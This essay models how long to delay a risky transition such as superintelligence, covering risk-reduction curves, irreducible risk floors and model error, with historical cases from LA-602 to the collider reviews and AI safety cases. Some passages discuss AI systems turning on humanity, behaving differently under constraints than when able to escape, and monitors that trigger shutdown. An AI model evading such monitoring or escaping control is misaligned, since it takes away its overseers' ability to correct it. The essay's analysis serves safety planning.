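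All of this assumes that the benefits of separate solutions add up, which may be wrong for a transition that can fail in several ways. Suppose ten problems remain, and each one left unsolved independently gives the transition a 50% chance of catastrophe. The chance of success is then about 0.1%. Each solution doubles it, so the last one raises it from 50% to 100%. If each problem also takes twice as much work as the one before, the chance of success rises by the same amount for each unit of work. Work on safety can therefore have constant or even increasing returns even when each problem takes more work than the last.

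### Returns to effort and returns to time

The risk-reduction curve depends on time, but the laws above concern effort, so converting between them requires knowing how fast effort grows.

Cotton-Barratt's explanation of *experience curves* suggests a law for risk. When an industry's total output doubles, the cost of each unit tends to fall by a fixed percentage. He explains this by supposing that producers find improvements at a logarithmic rate and that the improvements multiply: two that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. If safety measures work the same way, each removing a share of whatever risk is left, then risk falls as a power of cumulative effort. Let E be all the relevant work people have done, E0 its value today, g its yearly growth rate, and β a constant that measures how strongly effort reduces risk. Then

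p = p0·(E/E0)^(−β) and E = E0·e^(gT),

so p = p0·e^(−βgT).

This is the exponential curve from the earlier models, with r = βg. Risk can therefore keep falling at a constant proportional rate despite diminishing returns to effort, provided effort keeps growing at a constant rate. If β is 1 and cumulative effort grows by 20% a year, r is 20%. If that growth slows to 5%, r falls to 5%.

If safety measures instead remove fixed amounts of risk, risk falls linearly when effort grows exponentially. This is a firmer basis for McAleese's linear model than his own guess that diminishing returns would roughly cancel out the gains from more researchers and more relevant experiments. He added that the average rate of progress would be linear even if progress were not, but any curve has an average rate between two dates, and that average is little help in predicting the next year's progress.

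McAleese's numbers follow from Cotton-Barratt's first model under certain assumptions. Suppose the transition is safe only if researchers have solved one problem that takes between 1,000 and a million researcher-years, that they have done 32,000 so far, and that they cannot tell whether they have succeeded. The risk is then 50%. If cumulative effort doubles every ten years, the risk falls by one percentage point a year and reaches zero after fifty years, but only because the model sets a maximum difficulty. On McAleese's line, going from 2% to 1% takes one year, the same as going from 50% to 49%. If risk is instead inversely proportional to cumulative effort, that effort must grow by 2% to cut the risk from 50% to 49%, and must double to cut it from 2% to 1%.

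### The same research with and without growth

Suppose that β is 1, that today's risk is 50%, and that researchers have so far done five years' worth of work at the present yearly rate. If the field keeps growing by 20% a year, as it must have done to reach this position by steady growth, the risk follows p = 0.5·e^(−0.2T). If it stays at its present size, each year adds the same amount of work, and the risk follows a power law in time:

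p = 2.5/(5 + T).

The exponential and power-law curves both start at a risk of 50% and initially fall at a proportional rate of 20% a year. After one year, the risk is 40.9% on the exponential curve and 41.7% on the power-law curve. After twenty years, it is 0.9% on the exponential curve and still 10% on the power-law curve. The power-law risk takes five years to halve, ten more to halve again, and another twenty to halve a third time.

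The table shows the best date on each curve when u, the value of going without the technology, is zero. The first hazard is Ord's estimate of natural risk.

| Background hazard, λ | Best wait, exponential | Risk left | Best wait, power law | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 58 years | 0.0005% | 1,577 years | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 0.5% | 46 years | 4.9% |
| 1% | 11.8 years | 4.8% | 12.1 years | 15% |
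| 5% | 4.6 years | 20% | 3.4 years | 30% |

Diminishing returns to preparation time lengthen the best wait when the background hazard is low and shorten it when the hazard is high. In these examples, the change comes at a hazard of about 1.1% a year. During the first twelve and a half years, another year of preparation removes more risk on the exponential curve than on the power law. After that it removes more on the power law, because little risk remains on the exponential curve. When the hazard is high, waiting is worthwhile only during the early period, so the best wait is shorter on the power law. A low hazard makes it worthwhile to wait even for small reductions in risk, which continue for a very long time on the power law.

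The power law also makes the best date much more sensitive to the hazard. For small hazards, the wait is roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so a hazard one hundredth as large makes the wait about ten times as long. On the exponential curve, the same change adds only 23 years. The disagreement over whether to count only natural risks or also nuclear war and engineered pandemics therefore matters far more if the field stops growing.

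At any given hazard, the power law leaves more risk at the best date than the exponential model does. The best date can also be later and still have ten times the risk, as in the second row of the table.

Misjudging the curve lowers humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the transition by less than the difference in launch dates suggests. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% and a government launches after 23 years because it expects exponential progress. If the field never grows, the chance of survival is 89%, compared with 91% for the best wait of 46 years. The opposite mistake, waiting 46 years when progress is exponential, lowers the chance from 97% to 95%. At a hazard of 5%, either mistake lowers it by about half a percentage point.

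Sustained exponential growth is a strong assumption. After 23 years at 20%, the field would be doing a hundred times as much work each year as it does today. Cotton-Barratt notes that a field's share of the economy cannot grow exponentially for ever. If the growth stops after ten years, the risk falls exponentially until then and as a power law afterwards. With a hazard of 0.1%, the best wait is about 24 years, almost the same as with unbroken growth, but the risk at launch is 1.8% instead of 0.5%.

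Growth in the field is at least something people can observe, since funders can count researchers and see whether their number is still rising.

### Which work is worth doing early

So far every unit of effort has counted equally, regardless of when people make it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argues that the value of effort changes greatly with time, rising for some kinds of work and falling for others.

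Research on a specific danger is usually worth more when it is done later, because the distant future is hard to foresee. Early researchers may study the wrong risk, take the wrong approach, or solve a problem that mainstream research would have solved anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

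Other work gains from an early start. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, the sooner someone corrects its course, the less effort it wastes. Training and better organisation help for longer if they come first. Recruitment and fundraising can grow exponentially for a while. Ord suggests that an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work, although growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He thinks labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could be worth ten times as much as usual. He also mentions research that must go through many stages in order, but is least certain about how early that has to begin.

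A field that follows this advice will make little direct progress on safety at first and much more later. Risk will therefore barely fall at first and then fall faster, the reverse of the usual diminishing returns, even if each research problem is harder than the last.

Ord later added an argument from Cotton-Barratt for doing some specific research early, as a hedge against an early transition. If the transition comes soon, the field will have done little work by then, so each unit of work will have mattered more. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the transition comes when the field has done only as much work as it has today, and that otherwise it comes after ten times as much. If risk is inversely proportional to cumulative work, an extra unit removes a hundred times as much risk in the early case as in the late one. Work done now counts in both cases, while work planned for later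 counts only in the late one, so work of equal quality is worth about twelve times as much if done now. This slightly more than offsets a tenfold penalty for nearsightedness.

When Ord wrote, the median expert in a survey of 174 gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so Ord was planning for a period of 25 to 35 years. Some forecasts now put the decisive events much sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Luisa Rodriguez that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox 2026). For someone who accepts that forecast, Ord's reasoning now favours specific research over movement building, because the movement would have little time to grow and put its new members to use.

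### Judgements about AI

McAleese reached his 2022 figure of one percentage point a year in two ways, by guessing at progress over a short period and by guessing how long the whole problem would take to solve. He counted the problem as solved once the risk was around one in a thousand. Because both guesses were his own, their agreement adds little support for the figure.

More recent judgements tend to compare a rushed transition with a much slower one. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) is a detailed plan for the United States and China to slow AI development by agreement, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. It is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen describes the aim as spreading development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

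Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on humanity. Even if governments followed the plan, he would put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. If both figures describe the same risk, ten years of delay remove at least 35 percentage points, more than three times the reduction on McAleese's line, and the average value of r is at least 12% a year. This overstates the effect of time alone, because the plan also requires companies to publish their safety-relevant research and allows the pause to continue if alignment remains unsolved, so the 15% is not the risk of a launch fixed for 2040.

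He was vaguer about shorter delays, but thought that a few months, or even a year, would probably not be enough to solve alignment. He did not expect a decade to be enough if only humans did the research. He was more hopeful about a decade in which humans first build trustworthy AI researchers of about human ability, because a very large number of these, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, might finish the work in a few years. On this view, most of the useful effort comes near the end, and a longer delay helps mainly by giving humans time to reach the point where AI systems can safely do the research.

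In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith agrees that automated research makes a large difference, since human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but argues that the amount of time the AI researchers have still matters. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, also thinks that even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. Diminishing returns would support this view, because the first years of delay would remove the most risk. But if a solution takes a long effort, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem, a short delay may end before the solution arrives. For a race between two countries, Carlsmith gives a 50% or 60% chance of extinction if one of them rushes and 10% if neither does, but he made up these figures to illustrate the incentives and doesn't tie them to any number of years.

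A year of preparation could lower the risk a great deal even if it is too short to solve alignment. In Gan's model, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgements, a twelve-month pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. If the risk kept falling by the same proportion each year for ten years, it would fall well below 1%. Kokotajlo's estimate of 15% is much higher, which is consistent with either returns diminishing steeply after the first year or some of the danger remaining however much time is added.

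## Risk that no preparation removes

Kokotajlo thinks a 15% risk would remain after roughly a decade of careful preparation. A second decade might halve that figure or might hardly change it. On the exponential and power-law curves, a long enough wait makes the risk as small as anyone could want, but some risk may remain however long people prepare. This remaining risk is the *risk floor*, f.

Risk that no preparation removes can leave the best date for the transition unchanged, move it earlier or later, or make it better never to make the transition at all. The effect depends on whether this risk is added to today's estimate of the total risk or is already part of it, and on how good the world would be without the technology.

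### A floor on top of the reducible risk

Suppose the transition can fail in two independent ways. Preparation lowers the chance of one failure, the *reducible risk*, from s0 today to s(T) = s0·e^(−rT). The chance of the other failure is f at every date. The transition succeeds only if it avoids both, so

q(T) = (1 − f)(1 − s(T)).

If going without the technology is worth nothing (u = 0), a plan to go after T years is worth

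e^(−λT)q(T) = (1 − f) × e^(−λT)(1 − s(T)).

The floor multiplies the value of every date by the same factor, 1 − f, so it cannot change which date is best. With a reducible risk of 50%, an r of 10% and a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 39 years, both without a floor and with a floor of 45%. A 45% floor reduces the benefit of another year's preparation by 45%, because that share of the transitions it rescues would fail anyway, and it reduces the expected loss from another year of background hazard by the same proportion, because there is less to lose.

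Someone with u = 0 who learns of a new, irreducible danger therefore has no reason to change the date. In the example, the total risk today rises from 50% to 72.5%, and the risk at the best date rises from 1% to 46%. These increases are very bad news, but the chance of a safe transition falls by the same proportion at every date.

### A floor inside a fixed total

People often start from an estimate of the whole risk instead. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Such an answer is a total, and it leaves open how much of the risk preparation could remove. If the total today is p0 and f of it is irreducible, then

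p(T) = f + (p0 − f)e^(−rT).

With u = 0, waiting pays as long as r(p − f) > λ(1 − p), and the best wait is

(1/r)·ln[(p0 − f)(λ + r)/(λ(1 − f))].

In this case, a higher floor leaves less risk that preparation can remove, so there is less to gain from waiting and the best date is earlier. The table compares the two kinds of floor, with r at 10% and λ at 0.1%. Each pair of percentages gives the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition, first if the transition happens immediately and then if it happens at the best date.

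| Floor | Best wait, floor added to a reducible 50% | Chance of survival | Best wait, total fixed at 50% | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 years | 50% → 95% | 39 years | 50% → 95% |
| 30% | 39 years | 35% → 67% | 34 years | 50% → 67% |
| 45% | 39 years | 28% → 52% | 22 years | 50% → 53% |

In both calculations, the best plan is to wait until the reducible risk (the chance of the reducible failure if the irreducible one does not happen) falls to about 1%. If 45 points of a 50% total risk are irreducible, the reducible risk starts at only 9% (5/55), so it reaches 1% sooner. If 49.5 points are irreducible, it starts at about 1%, and the best date is now.

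If the total risk is held fixed, a floor also lowers the upper limit on the wait, whatever the shape of the curve. Even perfect preparation cannot raise the chance of success above 1 − f, so the best wait cannot exceed ln[(1 − f)/q(0)]/λ. For a total risk of 50% and a floor of 45%, the limit is 95 years at a hazard of 0.1%, compared with about 690 years without a floor. At a hazard of 2.5%, the limit is under four years with the floor and 28 years without it. Bostrom's average person would wait 9.4 years if a 50% risk fell by 10% a year. That person would wait 4.2 years if 30 points of the risk were irreducible, and would not wait at all if about 39 points were.

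Jones uses a curve of this kind to ask how much society should spend on reducing the risk from AI, with money in place of time. If N people each spend x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·e^(−αNx),

where δ0 is the risk without any spending, φ is the share that spending can remove and α measures how well the spending works. The floor is (1 − φ)δ0. His baseline is a one-time risk of 1%, half of it removable, and the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on reducing it for ten years. In his condition for the best amount, φ and δ0 appear only as the product φδ0, which is the removable risk. Halving the removable share therefore has the same effect as halving the whole risk, and brings the best spending down to 8.3% of GDP. If spending could remove less than about an eighth of the risk, it would be best to spend nothing. All of this is sensitive to φ, which Jones has to assume. In his simulations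 he lets it take any value from 0 to 1.

### When going without has value

If u is above zero, even a floor that comes on top of the reducible risk changes the best date. The value of the plan, V(T), can take the form

V(T) = u + e^(−λT)(q(T) − u),

which is the value of never going plus whatever the transition adds to it. With q(T) = (1 − f)(1 − s(T)), the last bracket becomes

(1 − f)[1 − s(T) − u/(1 − f)].

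The best date is therefore the same as it would be with no floor and with u replaced by u/(1 − f). The floor lowers the value of attempting the transition but not the value of going without it, so a year of waiting gives up less value and the best date moves later.

For a person with a background hazard of 2.5%, a reducible risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and a u of 0.4, the best wait without a floor is about 14 years. A floor of 50% raises the effective u to 0.8 and the best wait to 24 years. At a floor of 60%, the effective u is 1 and the best choice is never to go. Just below that floor, the best wait is long but gains very little. With a floor of 59%, it is 44 years, and the plan is worth 0.403, compared with 0.400 for never going.

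**Never making the transition is best when 1 − f is no greater than u.** Preparation cannot raise the chance of success above 1 − f, so if u is at least that high, the transition makes things worse at every date. If 1 − f is greater than u, and preparation eventually removes the rest of the risk, the chance of success will at some point exceed u, and making the transition then is better than never making it. Today's risk, the speed of research and the background hazard do not affect this rule. They determine only how long to wait when the transition is worth making.

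Bostrom calculated that the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch is 97% if life expectancy after the transition would be 1,400 years, and 33% if the transition would add just 20 years. A launch at any date is acceptable only if the floor, the risk that no preparation removes, is below the limit for that case. The 33% limit rises to 67% if life after the transition would also be twice as good. Discounting at 3% a year lowers the limit for a life expectancy of 1,400 years to 44%.

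When the total risk is fixed and u is positive, a floor can move the best date earlier or later. A larger floor reduces both the yearly gain from preparation and the yearly loss from waiting. If going today would be better than never going, the gain shrinks proportionally more than the loss, and the best date moves earlier. If it would be worse, the loss shrinks proportionally more, and the date moves later. For the same person with a u of 0.4, a floor of 30% within a total risk of 50% shortens the best wait from 14 years to 12. A floor of 50% within a total of 70% lengthens it from 17 years to 22.

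### What could make a risk irreducible

The problem may have no solution, however much research is done. Jones quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how humans can "have power over entities more powerful than us, forever". Suppose there is a 30% chance that the problem is unsolvable, and that otherwise the solution is equally likely to come in any of ten successive doublings of effort, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. After five doublings without success, the chance that no solution exists rises to 46%, and after eight it is 68%.

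However, an unsolvable problem puts a floor on the risk only if people go ahead without a solution. If researchers can recognise a real solution, a government can refuse to make the transition until it has one. The 30% is then the chance of ending up without the technology rather than the chance of catastrophe. The danger comes from committing to a date in advance or mistaking a false solution for a real one.

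Misuse is a different kind of danger, because a perfectly obedient system could still carry out a terrible order. Jones imagines a data centre full of Nobel-calibre AI biochemists inventing a virus ten times as deadly and virulent as smallpox. Alignment research may do nothing to reduce this danger. If so, f can be defined as the chance of catastrophic misuse once alignment has succeeded, and the algebra holds whether or not the two dangers are independent. A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that the powerful might align superintelligence with themselves and rule everyone else for ever, which could be worse than extinction. Counting such an outcome makes the rule stricter. If the irreducible failure is as bad as success is good, never making the transition is best when 1 − 2f is no greater than u, so even someone with a u of zero should refuse the transition if f is 50% or more.

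But whether misuse is irreducible depends on the kind of preparation. Laws, access controls and defences against pandemics might reduce it where alignment research cannot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists destructive technologies and concentration of power among the challenges to prepare for now, because they may arise before superintelligence can help. It sees limited value in preparing yet for others, such as nanotechnology, which will probably come late. A risk that people can do little about today is still reducible if they can reduce it later. The paper also warns that some opportunities to deal with concentration of power may close before superintelligence arrives, and a risk that was reducible would then become irreducible.

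The first trial may be a third source of this risk. Even when researchers can study the full system, it may behave differently under constraints than it would with the power to escape them, so the only complete test is the release that people are worried about. How much risk remains depends on whether people can try partial releases that they could reverse. This risk is separate from the chance that the risk estimate is wrong, which can limit how safe anyone may claim the transition to be.

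### A floor and a very slow curve

If the risk curve has a floor, the risk never falls below f, whereas on a very slow curve without a floor it eventually falls below any level above zero. In Bostrom's tables, a person who discounts the future at 3% a year and faces a 50% risk should never launch if safety makes no progress, but should wait 142 years if the risk falls by 0.1% a year. The two answers are almost the same to that person, because the chance of living another 142 years is under 3% and the prospect of a launch then adds less than one part in 100,000 to the value of never launching.

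For humanity, the same difference can be very large. Suppose that u is 0.6, that natural hazards are the only threat while people wait, and that the transition's risk today is 50%. If that risk cannot fall, the best choice is never to make the transition, which is worth 0.6. If it falls by 0.1% a year, the best choice is to wait about 7,100 years, which is worth 0.997.

Bostrom assumes no floor. In his most detailed model, the last phase of safety research lasts indefinitely, and the risk falls by 2% a year during it. For his average person without discounting, waiting during this phase is worthwhile only while the risk is above 54%, so below that level the slow decline has the same effect on the decision as a floor. But with a hazard of 0.1% a year and a u of zero, humanity should keep waiting until the risk is under 5%.

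A high risk today is therefore not enough to show that the technology should never exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard superintelligence as an almost certain disaster and want a worldwide ban of unlimited duration. On Bostrom's reading, they still seem to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay. That position implies that the risk falls slowly with preparation but does not stay high indefinitely.

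It would be very hard to tell from experience which kind of curve the risk was following. Compare a risk with a floor of 30%,

p = 0.3 + 0.2·e^(−0.1T),

with a slow power law,

p = 0.5·(1 + T/5)^(−0.2).

Both curves start at 50% and at first fall by two percentage points a year. They stay within four points of each other for a century, and nobody can estimate the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe that precisely. After a thousand years, the first is still at 30% and the second is at 17%. If u is 0.75, the transition is never worth making on the first curve, but on the second it becomes worth making after 155 years.

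People with a u that high do not have to choose between the curves for a long time, because waiting is the right choice today on both. With a u of zero and a hazard of 0.1%, the choice comes much sooner, because the best wait is 34 years with the floor and about 75 years on the power law. But following the wrong curve would then lower the chance of surviving both the wait and the transition by only about two percentage points.

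## Errors in the risk estimate as a lower limit

Even if a technology has no risk floor, estimates of its risk can be wrong. Suppose that, after decades of preparation, experts calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. The chance that their argument contains a serious mistake is probably much larger than one in a billion.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the experts' argument is sound, then

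P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A).

The experts' figure is only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if they have made no serious mistake. The *model error*, ε, is P(not A), the chance that the theory, calculation or assumptions behind the estimate are wrong. If h is the probability of catastrophe in that case, the second term of the formula is εh, the *error term*.

In their example, the experts' figure is one in a billion, and ε and h are each one in a thousand. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. The error term makes up almost all of the total, which would be practically the same if the experts' figure were one in a trillion.

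The argument may itself be flawed, as its three authors admit. Suppose there is a 90% chance that readers should take the experts' figure of 10⁻⁹ at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the experts' figure.

The least certain quantity in the formula is h. A mistake in a proof of safety only removes a reason for confidence, so h should be close to the risk one would have estimated without the proof. That risk can be negligible for an ordinary laboratory experiment and very large for a machine much smarter than its makers.

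### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues estimate ε roughly from how often people make mistakes in serious work. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where a calculation error can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve the wrong dose. Ord and colleagues conclude from these rates that one error per thousand simple calculations is not an unreasonable guess.

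None of these rates applies directly to a risk assessment. Many mistakes don't change a paper's conclusion, and a famous safety report gets more checking than a typical article. But a paper is retracted only if someone notices the mistake, so retraction rates leave out some serious errors. One in a thousand is best read as a guess at the order of magnitude.

A more careful estimate would separate three places where an argument can fail. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers need a theory of gravity (T), a model of the bodies involved and their positions (M), and a calculation based on that model (C). The argument is sound only if all three are good enough for the purpose, and the probability that they are is P(T)·P(M|T)·P(C).

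Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. The error was in his theory, because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats the planet, so checking his arithmetic again would not have helped. A second check would have saved the Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 through a calculation error, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

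### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might become hot enough to start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that could spread around the world. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who found ignition "incredibly impossible". The physicists were satisfied on this point before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the analysis as the Los Alamos report LA-602, dated August 1946, more than a year after the test.

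The report compares the energy that fusing nitrogen nuclei would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Where the authors lacked data, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide with enough energy, and that each reaction releases as much energy as possible.

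Even so, the losses always exceeded the gains. The authors called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor" and were uneasy about how quickly it fell as the temperature rose. At about 10 MeV, more than a hundred billion degrees, the losses were only around twice the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. If a much larger one did, the light inside the fireball would draw still more energy from the electrons and stop the reaction.

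The report ends less confidently than it begins. It leaves open a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and warns that even a reaction confined to a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

They gave no probability, but one circulated. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent recounts a 1959 interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent found nothing in LA-602 from which to derive such a number. Bethe, whom he consulted through an intermediary, thought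 that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

Bethe was very probably right about the physics, but confidence in a calculation can weaken at the moment of the test. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, James Conant, another leader of the project, saw the flash at Trinity and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Castle Bravo

The bomb designers' next famous calculation, which predicted the force of a hydrogen bomb, was wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested the bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, while the highest prediction was 6, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013). Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

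Ord and colleagues use the test as their main example of a bad model. They follow the usual account, in which the designers assumed that only one of the fuel's two lithium isotopes, lithium-6, would contribute much to the explosion. But the other, lithium-7, supplied most of the unexpected energy.

This account is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where they work, show lithium-7 contributing little to the yield. At their request, the rival laboratory at Livermore ran an independent check, and its codes gave similar results. The old explanation was plausible because measurements of lithium-7 did change greatly at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put the chance of one tritium-producing reaction at about a sixth of the value Los Alamos estimated for lithium-7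 that July. Bates and Chadwick suspect another weakness in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but say the real reason may never be fully understood.

Castle Bravo is still good evidence that experts with much at stake can be wrong by a factor of two or more. But nobody can now say with confidence whether the theory, the model or the calculation was at fault. The standard explanation contained a mistake for decades, even in internal Los Alamos documents.

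### The collider reviews

In 1999 some people feared that a new particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, might destroy the Earth. The main worry was a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of itself. For a disaster to happen, strangelets would have to be stable and negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to doubt all three.

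Two groups, one reporting to Brookhaven and one at the European laboratory CERN, added an argument from observation. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, yet the Moon survives and stars do not explode unusually often. The groups used this to derive upper bounds on the risk from running RHIC for ten years. The CERN group's main bound was 2 in 100 million. The Brookhaven group's bounds ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions.

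Kent objected to the conclusions that the groups drew from these numbers. With six billion people alive, a risk equal to CERN's bound means 120 expected deaths, and Brookhaven's weakest bound allows 60,000. He argued that no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. The CERN group had also claimed that its bound made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years, but at that level of risk RHIC would probably destroy the Earth during such a run. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew such remarks after Kent's criticism and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. In 2015 Kent corrected an error of his own, in which he had doubled one of Brookhaven's bounds.

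Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out another, less obvious flaw in 2005: the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. They corrected for this and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, but RHIC had by then been running for five years on the flawed argument. Ord and colleagues add that the CERN group's argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

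The main fear about CERN's Large Hadron Collider was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In a 2008 analysis, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed. Several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they do not, the collider's black holes could be more dangerous than those made by cosmic rays only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which also looks unlikely. If they do lose it, any black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have been made by cosmic rays, and would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

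*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a number can only be an estimate of P(X|A). Ord and colleagues praised the layered arguments but did not think the report should be the last word. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths and ε was 1 in 10,000, h would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for a value that low. The theoretical reasons for doubting that the collider could make a dangerous black hole might justify one, but a mistake in the theory could undermine those reasons too.

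### Independent arguments and shared assumptions

If three arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But if a tenth of each argument's 1% comes from an assumption that all three share, that chance rises to about one in a thousand, the probability that the shared assumption is false. A fourth argument based on the same assumption would barely lower the chance that all of them are flawed.

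The safety case for RHIC had this weakness. Kent notes that the observational bounds depend on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form, move and survive. If the theory is wrong, the bounds may be wrong too, so they are not independent of the theoretical reasons for doubting strangelets. Reviewers can therefore do more good by looking for assumptions that several arguments share than by adding another argument of the same kind.

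Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication, different theories and models that predict the same risk, and a "red team" to argue that the danger is real. They think such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. Kent also asked for a devil's advocate in the earlier *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He wrote that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe.

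### When the error term acts like a floor

Model error is uncertainty about the danger and does not add to the danger itself. Another year of calculation would not have changed whether the atmosphere could burn. Kent makes a similar point about the collider bounds, which are consistent with a true risk of zero. But for someone who must commit to a date now, an error term of 2% lowers the expected value of the transition as much as a 2% physical risk does.

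Checking an argument reduces the risk only if the result can change what people do. In the first example, ε and h are each one in a thousand. Suppose a review would find nine out of ten serious flaws. If the government will stop or redesign the project when the review finds a flaw, the chance of going ahead on a flawed argument falls to one in ten thousand, and the error term falls from one in a million to one in ten million. If the government will go ahead whatever the review finds, the error term stays at one in a million, even if the review makes officials more or less confident.

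The correction to the RHIC review improved the published argument. But as far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not try to renew its government authorisation afterwards, so the correction did not put the decision to go ahead at risk.

When people act on what they find, the error term also falls over time, but at its own rate. Checking is often slower than the research it checks, because the remaining mistakes are the ones that earlier reviewers missed. Suppose the total risk today is 50%, including an error term of 2% (a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it is). The other 48 percentage points fall at a rate of 10% a year. The table gives the best wait when u is zero, first if the error term never falls and then if checking reduces it at 2% a year.

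| Background hazard, λ | Best wait, constant error term | Best wait, error term falling at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 108 years | 300 years |
| 0.01% | 62 years | 79 years |
| 0.1% | 39 years | 41 years |
| 2.5% | 9.0 years | 9.1 years |

At a hazard of 0.1% or more, the error term can be treated as a fixed lower limit, because waiting to reduce it isn't worthwhile. For the exponential curve, once the rest of the risk is negligible, more checking justifies a delay only while the error term is above λ/(λ + c), where λ is the hazard and c is the rate at which checking reduces the error term. With c at 2% and a hazard of 0.1%, this threshold is 4.8%, and the error term is already below it. If natural hazards are the only threat, the threshold is 0.005%, and it is worth looking for mistakes for nearly two more centuries.

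Errors in the estimate also matter much less when the estimated risk is high. A calculated risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, so almost any mistake means the true risk is higher. An estimate of 50% may be wrong in either direction. If there is a 10% chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and the risk would then be 20%, the overall risk falls to 47%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", so model error gives little reason to adjust them upwards. Model error becomes important when someone claims that preparation has brought the risk down to 1% or less and that it is time to go ahead.

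### Confidence in AI safety cases

Such a claim about an AI system would probably take the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much confidence a safety case deserves. They examined a small part of a case about cyberattacks, the claim that if an AI system makes a new kind of attack possible, its developer will notice and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on monitors detecting the attack within one day, staff revising the safety case within another five, and the shutdown taking no more than one more.

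The fragment has seven components that must all hold. If they are independent, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. The authors expect that level to be extremely difficult to reach for any component, and a full case has many more components.

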